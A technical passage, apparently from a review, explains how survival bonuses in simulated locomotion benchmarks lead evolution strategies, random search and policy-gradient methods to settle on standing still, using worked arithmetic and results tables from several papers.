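The evidence suggests that the default Humanoid reward creates the second trap, standing still. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found linear policies, which are plain matrices of weights, that average more than 11,500 points on Humanoid. They removed the survival bonus for training but restored it for the test. A Humanoid that stands still gets about 5,000 points on the same test. At today's forward weight of 1.25, the extra 6,500 points would correspond to an average running speed of about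 5 metres per second.

This is consistent with the break-even formula, which gives f* = 0 for a gait that never falls. Even with a bonus of 5,000, a reliable walk would earn more than standing, as long as its forward reward exceeded any extra penalty for moving.

A large bonus can make standing still the optimal policy only if the robot sometimes falls even with its best available gait. Suppose the best walk lasts 950 steps on average. With a bonus of 5, walking earns more than standing at any speed above about 0.2 metres per second, so the risk of a fall hardly matters. With a bonus of 100, the threshold rises to about 4.2 metres per second, and a robot that can't move that fast would earn more by standing. At the default settings, though, the bonus mainly changes which policies a learner can reach.

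The survival bonus also makes scores harder to interpret. Mania and colleagues note that earlier papers had used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as marks of success on Humanoid. The lower figure is half of what a robot earns by standing still. The higher one requires an average speed of only about 0.2 metres per second, ignoring penalties. They set their own threshold at 6,000, noting that a Humanoid can score more than 5,000 by standing for most of an episode and falling forward at the end.

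### Testing three sizes of bonus

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained PyBullet's Walker2D with TD3, a replay-based method, using survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They ran each setting with the same ten random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. These bonuses correspond to discounted penalties of 0, 100 and 500 points for a fall, by the conversion derived earlier.

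They tested every policy with the bonus switched off. Otherwise, a Walker2D trained with a bonus of 5 could have earned an excellent-looking score of 5,000 points for standing. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an AI agent repeatedly adjusts the reward weights for a four-legged robot, had the same problem. Total rewards differed between its configurations, but tracking quality was similar throughout once the velocity-tracking reward was divided by its weight.

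The results of the three settings were as follows:

- With no bonus, Walker2D had too much difficulty discovering a basic walking gait. The local optimum was falling forward.
- A bonus of 1, PyBullet's default, gave a much higher test return than either of the others.
- A bonus of 5 produced a character that balanced but never stepped forward.

This is direct evidence for both traps, in the order expected from the arithmetic. But it covers only one robot, one algorithm and three widely spaced bonus values, so we can't tell where between 1 and 5 the robot starts standing still instead of walking. The results are averaged over ten runs, so we also can't tell how many ended in each trap. Reda and colleagues caution that their benchmarks are fairly simple and that other algorithms may respond differently.

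They also conclude that a survival bonus is necessary, but other experiments show that it isn't always. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained TD3 without the bonus on the MuJoCo versions of Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. TD3 learned to move in all three tasks when falls ended the episode, and failed in all three when they didn't. A version of TD3 with a memory of recent steps showed the same pattern and learned faster.

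The two studies may differ because their simulators penalise effort differently. PyBullet does so in more ways, so an untrained Walker2D without a bonus may lose points on most steps and gain by falling quickly. MuJoCo's control costs for Hopper and Walker are tiny, so falling early saves little. Sun and colleagues may also have had a substitute for the bonus. Their general method adds a separate reward on the step that breaks a constraint, and if that reward was negative in these runs, it would have penalised falling.

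Kota and colleagues also used no survival bonus in their reward for Walker, and the policy-gradient method TRPO still averaged a return of 911 over the whole of training, in episodes of at most 500 steps. A 30-step dive would need a speed of about 30 metres per second to score that much, so at least some of the policies must have learned to travel. The results varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 681. These experiments and the random search of Mania and colleagues suggest that a learner can do without the bonus if the other terms of the reward don't penalise staying upright.

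### Why joint-angle targets make standing easier to find

In much recent work in animation and robotics, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint instead of a torque, and a simple controller computes the torque:

τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

q is the joint's current angle, q̄ the target angle, q̇ the joint's angular velocity, and k_p and k_d are constants set by the designer. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists motion. In the experiments by Reda and colleagues, the policy set new targets 60 times a second and the controller recalculated the torques 300 times a second.

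Reda and colleagues found that training with joint targets was more prone to local optima than training with torques. This is because a policy that outputs targets can choose the same angles at every step and let the springs hold the pose, while one that outputs torques has to keep correcting them to stay upright. Standing still with constant targets is relatively easy to learn, and the survival bonus rewards it. The problem was worst in Walker2D.

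The same property was useful in the pendulum study by Hämäläinen and colleagues. When they used CMA-ES to search for a sequence of actions that kept the pendulum upright, the search was considerably more efficient with target angles than with torques. One reason is that each target depends less on the actions before it, so an early mistake does less damage later. But their pendulum only had to balance, and when it started upright, the best target was zero at every step. A robot that has to walk gets stuck if it settles on a constant output.

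Reda and colleagues dealt with the problem by widening the range of starting poses. By default, PyBullet starts each joint at a random angle within 0.1 radians of zero. They instead drew the starting angles from a fraction κ of each joint's full range. For Walker2D, they used κ = 0.3 for the first 180,000 steps of experience, then returned to the default. For the other robots, they raised the exploration noise from 0.1 to 0.2.

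They don't explain why wider starts help, but the likely reason is that the policy has to learn to respond to the robot's state. One fixed set of targets may hold up a robot that always begins in nearly the same pose, but it is much less likely to steady one that begins with its legs bent at random. Learning to respond gives the policy some practice at moving the legs before it settles into standing still.

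Their separate experiments on starting poses in the ordinary environments suggest that κ = 0.3 was a sensible choice for Walker2D. Policies trained and tested at that width scored 2,359, against 2,459 for the default start. At κ = 1, the score fell to 585. Policies trained only from the default start scored 644 when tested at κ = 0.3, which shows that their skill was narrow.

Even with these measures, training with joint targets was often faster at first but could settle at a lower return than training with torques. Reda and colleagues consider targets far better suited to imitating recorded motion, because the recording supplies a good pose at each moment and the policy only has to adjust it.

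Motor strength matters too. Reda and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which Farzad Abdolhosseini scaled the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained with PPO. Weaker motors made the robot more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, and below a certain limit it never learned to walk. One possible reason, based on the break-even formula, is that a weak robot cannot produce the speed that would make an unstable gait worth more than standing.

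### The balance in newer work

Later papers on humanoids and quadrupeds seldom isolate the size of the survival bonus, and the closest experiments vary related reward terms. *FLAM* (2025) rewards a humanoid for resembling stable poses generated by a foundation model, a large pre-trained network, and tests different weights for this reward on four tasks. Running improved significantly with a smaller weight, while walking, standing and opening a door were not very sensitive to it. *FLAM* explains that too little weight may leave the robot unable to stabilise itself, while too much may lead it to imitate stable poses and neglect the task. This explanation matches the two traps, although the clearest measured effect is the harm from too much weight in running.

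In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) changed the bonus on Humanoid almost by accident. They used a vision-language model, which can assess images, to rate how the robot's gait looked from 0 to 10. The rating was updated only every 200,000 steps, so every step between updates received the same extra reward. As they point out, this has much the same effect as adjusting the alive bonus.

Removing this term from the full method, or changing its weight fourfold, had no measurable effect. These changes were too small to show much about how sensitive Humanoid is to the bonus. At the usual weight, a rating of 6 adds 0.05 points per step, which is 1% of Humanoid's default bonus.

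Few papers vary the bonus, but we can compare the sizes that different papers use. *REvolve* (2024), in which language models write reward functions, includes a humanoid reward with a bonus of 15 per step, three times the default. The same reward gives 3.125 points for each metre per second of speed, two and a half times the default. In two recent quadruped rewards, the survival bonus is much smaller than the maximum reward for matching a commanded velocity. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) gives 0.75 for staying alive and up to 7 for matching the velocity. *Around the World* (2026), which trains a 270-gram robot, gives 0.2 for survival and up to 3 for matching its commanded forward speed.

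We can compare these using the fraction b/(b + f), the share of an episode that a gait must last to earn as much reward as standing still throughout. The table uses a speed of 1 metre per second for the first three rows and perfect tracking for the quadrupeds. It counts only the two terms shown and assumes that a fall ends the episode.

| Reward | Bonus b | Forward reward f | Share of the episode needed |
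|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, default | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Humanoid, default | 5 | 1.25 | 80% |
| *REvolve*, humanoid | 15 | 3.125 | 83% |
| *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* | 0.75 | 7 | 10% |
| *Around the World* | 0.2 | 3 | 6% |

Tripling the Humanoid's bonus hardly changes the balance, because the forward reward rises with it. The quadruped rewards weaken the pull towards standing still, but less than they seem to, because both also reward the robot for matching a commanded turning rate, with up to 5 points in the torque-driven project and 1.5 in *Around the World*. When the command is to go straight ahead, the correct turning rate is zero, so a motionless robot collects the full turning reward on every step, in effect a second survival bonus. If we count this as part of b, the share of the episode that a gait must last rises from 10% to 45% in the torque-driven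 project, and from 6% to 36% in *Around the World*.

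## Why evolution strategies and random search settle on standing still

Parameter-space search learns from one number per episode, the return. Once a policy stands for all 1,000 timesteps, most changes to its weights that make the robot step also make it fall, and the robot loses more reward by falling than it gains by stepping. The search then moves the weights away from stepping. Several research groups have run into this problem and removed the survival bonus during training, but others have trained policies that walk well with the bonus in place.

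### The update rules

Mania and colleagues call their method Augmented Random Search, or ARS. The policy is a matrix M that multiplies the state to give the torques. In the version of Humanoid that researchers used at the time, the state had 376 numbers, so M has 17 × 376 = 6,392 entries. All of them start at zero, which means that the first policy applies no torque. Each round of training then has six steps:

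1. Draw N random matrices δ of the same size as M, with each entry taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each δ, build two policies, M + νδ and M − νδ, where ν is a small number that sets the size of the perturbation.
3. Run an episode with each of the 2N policies and record the two returns of each pair, r₊ and r₋.
4. Sort the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the top K.
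5. Compute σ_R, the standard deviation of the 2K returns that are left.
6. Update the matrix, with a step size α and a sum over the directions kept:

M ← M + α/(Kσ_R) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)δ

M moves along δ if the policy on the plus side did better, and the opposite way if the one on the minus side did.

Without steps 4 and 5, this is basic random search, which Mania and colleagues describe as at least 50 years old. They added the division by σ_R because returns spread out during training. Once a Humanoid scores well, some perturbations make it fall early and others do not. Without the division, its updates at iteration 300 would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. They also rescale each state variable by its running mean and standard deviation, so that one perturbation affects all the inputs to a similar degree. Without this rescaling, they could not train a linear policy for Humanoid.

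OpenAI's evolution strategy, which Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses nearly the same rule for a vector of weights θ and n random perturbations ε:

θ ← θ + α/(nν) × Σ rᵢεᵢ

It also tests perturbations in mirrored pairs, so the terms for ε and −ε combine into (r₊ − r₋)ε, as in ARS. But it replaces the returns with their ranks before computing the update. As Mania and colleagues describe, it then passes the result to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's recent updates. Its policies are neural networks, and it shrinks their weights slightly at every update (weight decay).

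### One update from a standing Humanoid

Take a Humanoid that already stands for the whole episode, and ignore its costs. One perturbation makes it step forward with a forward reward of 2 per step, about 1.6 metres per second, until it falls at step 200. It collects 200 × (5 + 2) = 1,400 points. The mirror image of that perturbation leaves the robot standing, for 5,000 points. The weight on this direction is

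1,400 − 5,000 = −3,600

so the update moves the matrix away from the change that produced the steps. Without the bonus, the same two episodes score 400 and 0. The weight is then +400, and the matrix moves towards stepping.

To see where the sign comes from, write F for the forward reward summed over an episode and T for the number of steps before it ends. The difference between the two returns is

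r₊ − r₋ = (F₊ − F₋) + b(T₊ − T₋)

which in the example is 400 + 5 × (200 − 1,000). The second part outweighs the first for any bonus above 0.5, so even Hopper's bonus of 1 would give the wrong sign, with a weight of −400. The time limit matters in the same way. If episodes stopped after 280 steps, standing would earn 1,400 points and the pair would tie. Under a shorter limit, the step forward would win even with a bonus of 5.

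When both robots last the whole episode, T₊ equals T₋ and the bonus cancels. A Humanoid that shuffles slowly therefore scores about 60 points more than one that stands still, with or without the bonus. A search can leave the standing pose through such shuffles if some of its perturbations produce them and their small advantage isn't lost among the much larger score differences that falls cause.

### What scaling, ranking and selection do to the signal

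Suppose a round contains just two pairs of policies. One policy takes the step that ends in a fall, another shuffles, and the mirror image of each stands. The ranks run evenly from −0.5 for the worst of the four policies to 0.5 for the best, and tied policies share the average of their ranks.

| Pair and method | Weight with the bonus | Weight without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Step and fall, raw returns | −3,600 | +400 |
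| Step and fall, divided by σ_R | −2.3 | +2.4 |
| Step and fall, ranks | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Shuffle, raw returns | +60 | +60 |
| Shuffle, divided by σ_R | +0.04 | +0.36 |
| Shuffle, ranks | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, σ_R, makes the steps with and without the bonus about equally long, but they still point in opposite directions. It also makes the shuffle's weight about ten times smaller when the bonus is present, because the fall increases σ_R.

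Ranking can't reverse a sign either, since it keeps the order of the returns, but it does change the balance between the two pairs. In raw returns, the push away from stepping is sixty times as strong as the push towards shuffling, while in ranks the two are equal. This fits Salimans and colleagues' report that ranking limits the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training. Ranking may not help, though, because it magnifies every small difference. A Humanoid that stands with slightly less effort than its neighbours gets a better rank, so the update may improve the standing pose instead of getting the robot to move.

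Selecting the top directions has a similar double effect, because ARS ranks each pair by its better member. With the bonus, a pair in which one member stands and the other steps and falls ranks at 5,000 points, so it can stay in the update, where the step gets a negative weight. ARS first drops the pairs in which both members step and fall, say for 1,400 and 1,200 points, although comparing them could have shown which of two steps is better. Without the bonus, a pair with scores of 400 and 200 would rank near the top, and a pair of motionless robots would rank at the bottom.

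### Why the pose can last

ARS trains deterministic policies, which give the same torques in the same state. If a set of torques balances the body, its state barely changes, so the policy gives almost the same torques again and nothing disturbs the pose until the episode ends. The starting pose still varies randomly, but the differences are small and occur only once per episode.

Policies that add noise to their actions disturb the body at every step, so they never stop moving. Mania and colleagues suggest that the task designers probably included the survival bonus to help such policies. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, propose the same explanation for a difference they saw when they swapped rewards between an evolution strategy and PPO. Their evolution strategy also adds noise to the actions, but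 with a standard deviation of only 0.01. That is 2.5% of the Humanoid's maximum torque of 0.4, which is probably too little to upset a stable stance.

Lehman and colleagues proposed in 2017 that evolution strategies favour policies that are robust to changes in their weights. If so, this might be a second reason the search settles on standing. The idea follows from the objective, which Salimans and colleagues show is the average return of the perturbed policies around θ, not the return of θ itself. They describe this average as a "Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective". A policy scores well on it only if nearby policies also earn high returns.

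The effect can be large enough to change which policy is best. A Humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second earns 6,250 points. If a share p of its perturbed copies fall at step 200, earning 1,250 points each, and the rest keep walking, the copies average 6,250 − 5,000p. If every perturbed copy of a standing Humanoid keeps standing, those copies average 5,000, so walking is better only if p is below one quarter. Without the bonus, the averages are 1,250 − 1,000p for walking and zero for standing, so walking is better even if every copy falls.

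With the bonus, standing can therefore be the true optimum of the blurred objective even though walking has the higher return. In that case, more episodes would not help, but smaller perturbations might. The argument holds only if the stance is sturdier than the walk. If a share q of the standing copies also fall at step 200, walking scores higher when p < 0.25 + 0.8q, which is always true if the walk is no more fragile than the stance.

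Mania and colleagues attribute the growth of σ_R on Humanoid to perturbations that make high-scoring policies fall early, which suggests that good gaits are fragile. However, they trained those policies without the survival bonus and give no matching figures for policies that stand, so the available measurements don't show whether standing policies are less fragile. A direct test would add the same noise to the weights of a standing policy and a walking policy and count how often each falls.

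### Subtracting the bonus during training

When Mania and colleagues ran ARS with Gym's default rewards, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps, which they call likely local optima. They explain that the survival bonus discourages the search from trying policies that fall early, even though it must try such policies to discover walking. They therefore trained without the bonus and restored it only for testing. They don't count how many runs ended in standing still, so how often the search got stuck in their experiments is unknown.

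With the bonus removed, the best policies scored far above a motionless robot on all four tasks:

| Task | Return for standing still, ignoring costs | Best average return with ARS |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 11,600 |

Each score is the average over 100 episodes for the best policy found across three random seeds and all the settings tried. The scores therefore show what a linear policy can achieve, rather than how well a typical run does. Ignoring penalties, Walker2d's score corresponds to a speed of more than 10 metres per second, about the pace of an elite sprinter.

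Selecting the top directions helped considerably under this reward. To reach a set score on Walker2d, ARS needed an average of 89,600 episodes using every direction and 24,000 using only the best ones. On Ant, the number dropped from 60,533 to 20,800. On Humanoid, ARS took 142,600 episodes to pass 6,000 points with or without selection.

Mania and colleagues then repeated the training with 100 new random seeds per task, using the settings they had chosen with the first three seeds. ARS succeeded in about 70% of runs on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded in 20%. On Humanoid, with 48 processors, half of the seeds passed 6,000 points within 21 minutes and three quarters within 45.

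Training can therefore still fail without the bonus. Mania and colleagues report that some of the unsuccessful seeds only needed more time, while others led to locally optimal behaviour, but they don't break the failures down by type. On Walker2d, some seeds may have learned to fall forward, as Reda and colleagues saw when they trained their own Walker2D without a bonus, though with a different algorithm and simulator. On Humanoid, the slower seeds produced odd gaits, such as hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. All of these can earn forward reward, because it depends on travel in one direction, regardless of which way the body faces.

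### The same change in ClipUp and NuEMT

Two later projects made the same change to the reward, using methods different enough from ARS to show that the problem isn't specific to it. In *ClipUp*, Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020) trained linear policies with PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), which perturbs the policy's weights in mirrored pairs. They replaced the Adam optimizer with ClipUp, which scales every new gradient to the same length, adds it to a running velocity, and reduces the velocity if it exceeds a maximum.

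Toklu and colleagues report that their robots stood still, as Mania and colleagues' had, and they removed the survival bonus on Walker2d and Humanoid. Their standard set-up for these tasks used ranks in place of returns. If the robots stood still under that set-up, ranking was not enough to get them moving, as we would expect from the worked example.

PGPE also adjusts how far it perturbs each weight, and the bonus can affect this too. For a weight with search width σ and perturbation δ, a pair of policies contributes

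((r₊ + r₋)/2 − r̄) × (δ² − σ²)/σ

to the change in the width, where r̄ is the average return of the whole population. Around the standing Humanoid, let a large perturbation give 1,400 and 5,000 points, and a small one 5,000 points on both sides. The average of all four returns is 4,100. The large perturbation averages 900 below that and the small one 900 above, and both results reduce the width. Without the bonus, the large pair scores 400 and 0 and the small pair scores nothing, so both results increase it. The bonus thus narrows the search around the standing pose just when it needs to look further away. ARS and OpenAI's evolution strategy keep the size of their perturbations fixed and avoid this effect.

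Toklu and colleagues also adjust the population size. To get reliable gradients while most robots still fall immediately, they add policies until the population's episodes contain enough steps in total. For Humanoid, they start with 200 policies and add more, up to 3,200, until the total reaches 150,000 steps, which is an average of 750 for each of the initial 200. This could not have helped a population that already stood, because motionless robots meet the requirement without any added policies.

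With the survival bonus removed, Humanoid passed 6,000 points under both Adam and ClipUp, though the optimiser still mattered. At a higher step size, all 30 runs with ClipUp reached that score, but 8 of 30 fell short when Toklu and colleagues switched off ClipUp's velocity limit.

They removed the survival bonus for PyBullet's Humanoid, which is harder than the MuJoCo version. They also cut the time limit from 1,000 steps to 200, reasoning that the hardest part is starting a forward gait. Each change reduces the relative value of standing still, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The median of ten runs reached the solving score of 3,500 after about 15 hours on 64 virtual processors.

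*Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents NuEMT, a method built on OpenAI's evolution strategy. NuEMT trains on the full task and shorter versions of it at the same time. With three tasks, for example, the episodes last a third, two thirds and all of the normal length. Policies that work in short episodes influence the search in longer ones, and the method shifts computing time towards the short tasks that prove most useful.

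Cutting episodes to a third of 1,000 steps, without changing the reward, would still leave them too long for the Humanoid in the worked example. It would earn 1,400 points if it fell at step 200, but about 1,670 if it stood for all 333 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that the bonus encouraged their Humanoid to stand on the spot until time ran out, and they subtracted 5 points from every step's reward during training. Their policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the problem isn't limited to linear policies.

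### Searches that walked with the bonus in place

Salimans and colleagues reached 6,000 points on Humanoid in a median time of 10 minutes with 1,440 processor cores, and about 11 hours on a single machine with 18, over seven repetitions. They describe the task as the standard Humanoid from Gym and mention no change to the reward in their account of the method, so they probably kept the bonus. If they did, 6,000 points means an average forward reward of at least 1 per step, or about 0.8 metres per second, and their search got past standing. Like ARS, it found Humanoids that walked sideways or backwards.

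A cap on episode length may have accidentally helped evolution strategies avoid settling on standing still. "Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" describes a cap that is adjusted during training so that a few long episodes don't delay all the other processors, and gives twice the average length as an example. If most Humanoids fall after about 100 steps, this cap limits every episode to 200 steps, and standing can earn only 1,000 points. A robot that steps forward for 200 steps and earns 1,400 then scores higher. The advantage is temporary, because the cap rises as more of the population learns to stay up.

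Their results on the simpler robots contain a hint that standing still slowed the search without stopping it. Salimans and colleagues compared the number of simulated steps that their evolution strategy and TRPO needed to reach successive fractions of TRPO's final progress:

| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.53 times TRPO's steps | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 7.88 |
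| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which have no survival bonus and no early termination, the evolution strategy needed fewer steps than TRPO throughout. On Hopper and Walker2d, it was faster up to 25% of TRPO's final score and much slower after that. TRPO's final scores were about 3,400 on Hopper and 3,800 on Walker2d, so the 25% mark was roughly 850 to 950 points and the 50% mark was 1,700 to 1,900. A robot that stands still scores 1,000, so the slowdown occurred where it would if the search had stalled on standing still.

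The pattern has other possible explanations, since Hopper and Walker2d are also harder to balance. A comparison with ARS, which trained without the bonus, doesn't show whether the bonus is responsible. In the figures Mania and colleagues collected, ARS reached TRPO's score on Hopper in about a sixteenth of the steps the evolution strategy took, but it also needed only about a fifth as many on HalfCheetah, where there was no bonus to remove.

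Pagliuca and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the bonus can stay. They state that their reward for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid included it. They trained neural networks with four evolution strategies. CMA-ES and xNES (exponential natural evolution strategies) learn which weights should change together. The simpler sNES (separable natural evolution strategies) learns only a search width for each weight. The fourth is OpenAI's method. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the best policies' returns over 20 runs per method, or 10 for Humanoid.

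| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, ignoring costs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| CMA-ES | 3,086 ± 662 | 3,216 ± 601 | not run |
| xNES | 3,195 ± 668 | 3,256 ± 651 | not run |
| sNES | 3,171 ± 578 | 2,987 ± 820 | 3,994 ± 993 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 3,284 ± 764 | 5,087 ± 791 | 5,661 ± 1,399 |

CMA-ES and xNES could not handle the 166,673 weights of the Humanoid network. On Hopper and Walker2d, every method averaged at least about three times the return for standing still. A survival bonus of 1 evidently doesn't trap these searches in general, although it can give an individual update the wrong sign, as in the worked example.

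The Humanoid results are much weaker. sNES averaged less than the return for standing, so its robots often fell before the end, unless they lost reward in some other way. OpenAI's strategy averaged 661 points more than standing, which would mean about half a metre per second if all ten robots walked without falling. But seven robots that stood and three that scored 7,200 would produce the same average. The large standard deviation makes a mixture like this likely, but we can't tell from the returns alone how many robots walked.

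The difference between the tasks agrees with the break-even arithmetic, since a gait must last longer in Humanoid than in Hopper or Walker2d to break even. However, the success on Walker2d conflicts with the results of Toklu and colleagues, who saw robots stand still there too. Toklu and colleagues used linear policies, while Pagliuca and colleagues used networks with 50 hidden units and slightly noisy actions. On Hopper, Pagliuca and colleagues also restricted each torque to ten possible values. Salimans and colleagues introduced this restriction because smooth actions could hamper exploration, and it may also make a motionless pose harder to hold. No published comparison has varied these features one at a time with the bonus in place, so the reason for the disagreement is still unknown.

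The success on Hopper does not carry over to every version of the task. In PyBullet, which penalizes effort more heavily, Pagliuca and colleagues found that OpenAI's evolution strategy produced robots that stood still in most runs on Hopper and Walker2D under the default reward.

*Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* describes evolution strategies as global search methods that are less likely to get stuck in a local optimum. In its experiments, they outperform the gradient-based methods on Swimmer with linear policies, and on HalfCheetah they beat PPO but not SAC. Neither task has a survival bonus. "Global" is also a poor description of how these methods search once a Humanoid has learned to stand still, because they sample from a normal distribution centred on the current policy. If a good walking policy is many times the distribution's width away,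 they will almost never sample it directly and have to reach it through a series of improvements.

### Local optima without a bonus

Recent work shows that evolution strategies also get stuck when the reward contains no survival bonus. Pagliuca (2026), in *Enhancing Performance of Evolutionary Strategies with Symmetric Sampling (Furthermore, Weight Decay)*, studied CMA-ES, sNES and xNES on PyBullet's HalfCheetah and Hopper. Hopper's reward was forward travel alone, while HalfCheetah's also subtracted 0.1 for each joint at the end of its range. He describes the original algorithms as stuck in local optima and tests whether two features of OpenAI's strategy, symmetric sampling (mirrored pairs) and weight decay, would let them escape.

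| Method | HalfCheetah, original | HalfCheetah, mirrored pairs | Hopper, original | Hopper, mirrored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 325 | 1,192 | 1,428 | 1,533 |
| sNES | 296 | 1,328 | 827 | 1,158 |
| xNES | 351 | 1,561 | 1,619 | 1,793 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. On HalfCheetah, mirrored pairs roughly quadrupled the return, a statistically significant improvement for all three methods. On Hopper, the gains were small and not significant. Pagliuca links the poor results to weights that grow too large. With mirrored pairs, the average weight size in the HalfCheetah policies fell from 8.9 to 1.1 for CMA-ES and from 26.7 to 7.7 for xNES.

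This obstacle is different from the one the bonus creates, and mirrored pairs don't prevent standing still. Mania et al. (ARS), Toklu et al. (PGPE) and Zhang et al. (NuEMT) all used them and still had to remove the bonus.

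## How noisy actions and discounting help policy-gradient methods

PPO learned to walk with the same PyBullet reward that led OpenAI's evolution strategy to stand still. Three differences between the methods could explain this. PPO assigns credit to single actions instead of whole episodes. It adds enough noise to its actions to disturb a motionless pose. It also discounts future reward, which shrinks the bonuses that a standing robot collects late in an episode.

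### Credit for single actions

In a policy-gradient method, the network outputs an average action for each state, and the method draws the actual action from a normal distribution around that average. After collecting some experience, it changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α × Σ Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability density for the action taken, and ∇log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that density. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much more reward followed the action than the learner's estimate for that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in similar states, and a negative one makes it less likely.

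The expectation comes from a critic, which here estimates the discounted return V(s) from each state. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Take a Humanoid that steps forward, earns 7 points per step and falls at step 200. At step 50, the critic estimates its future return at 400. A slightly faster stride takes it to a state worth 401, so the stride has an advantage of

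7 + 0.99 × 401 − 400 ≈ +4

At step 195, it puts a foot down badly and moves from a state worth 380 to one worth 34. The advantage of that action is

7 + 0.99 × 34 − 380 ≈ −339

The update makes the stride more likely and the stumble less likely, even though both happened in the same failed episode. Parameter-space search uses only the episode's return, so it would move away from both if the policy with the opposite perturbation stood until the end of its episode.

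PPO uses a modified version of this update. Let ρ be the probability density of an action under the new policy divided by its density under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than before. An action with a negative advantage stops contributing once it is 20% less likely. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe the purpose as preventing the policy from moving too far from the previous one. The clip limits the size of a change and leaves its direction alone, so the stride still gains and the stumble still loses.

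Credit is less precise in practice than in this example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the learner credits an action with the reward that accumulates over the rest of the run, so random actions later can make good early steps look worse. Suppose the learner used the actual rewards after the stride instead of the critic's estimate for the next state. Those rewards would total about 317 discounted points if the robot fell 60 steps later and about 545 if it fell 150 steps later. That difference is far larger than the 4 points the stride was worth. A good critic removes much of this variation, and averaging over many episodes reduces the rest, but the critic is poor early in training.

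### Why a noisy robot can't rest in a pose

Suppose a Humanoid's policy has found torques that would hold it upright, but the noise in its actions topples it with probability p at each step. Within the limit of 1,000 steps, it stays up for an average of

(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰) / p

steps and collects 5 points for each of them.

| Chance of toppling per step | Average steps upright | Average bonus collected |
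|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 632 | 3,160 |
| 0.0001 | 952 | 4,760 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At a probability of 0.01, the pose earns a tenth of what it would earn without noise. A Humanoid that steps forward with a forward reward of 2 per step and falls at step 200 earns 1,400 points, which is now more than the pose earns. Noise will probably shorten that gait too, but it would still earn 700 points if it lasted only 100 steps.

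To collect more of the bonus, the policy has to respond when the body tips. This active balance is harder to learn than a fixed set of torques but closer to walking, since a legged body often has to move a foot to recover.

The same account explains why policy-gradient methods seem to need the bonus. Evolution strategies can find weights that produce a walk directly, because the robot carries out its actions almost exactly. Policy-gradient methods add noise to the actions, so the robot has to learn to stay up despite the noise before it can walk. If it learns to stay up for 30 steps instead of 20 while making no progress, a bonus of 5 per step raises its return by 50 points. Without the bonus, its return doesn't change, so nothing reinforces the improvement.

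Milano and Nolfi found a similar difference outside locomotion, in the Atari games Centipede and Breakout. In both games, OpenAI's evolution strategy learned to move the player to one spot and keep it there. PPO's players kept moving, which Milano and Nolfi attribute to the strong noise in their actions. Noise evidently prevents agents from learning to stay still, whether or not that is a good strategy. Staying still is a very good strategy in Centipede, where the evolution strategy scored higher, but a local optimum in Breakout, where PPO scored higher.

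The protection may not last, because PPO learns the size of its noise along with the rest of the policy. According to Milano and Nolfi, the noise starts high and usually shrinks during training. The bonus may speed this up. If large deviations from an upright pose lead to falls, they have negative advantages, and the update makes them rarer. Once the chance of toppling has dropped from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step, the pose earns nearly ten times as much reward. A learner that hasn't begun to walk by then could still settle on standing.

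### What discounting does to the comparison

A Humanoid that stands indefinitely has a discounted return of b/(1 − γ), or 500 points. One that moves with a forward reward of f and falls after T steps has a return of

(b + f)(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The two are equal when f reaches

f* = bγᵀ / (1 − γᵀ)

The table gives this value for b = 5, next to the undiscounted break-even value for a limit of 1,000 steps.

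| Gait falls after | f* with γ = 0.99 | f* with γ = 0.999 | f* without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 7.7 | 97 | 95 |
| 100 steps | 2.9 | 48 | 45 |
| 200 steps | 0.8 | 23 | 20 |
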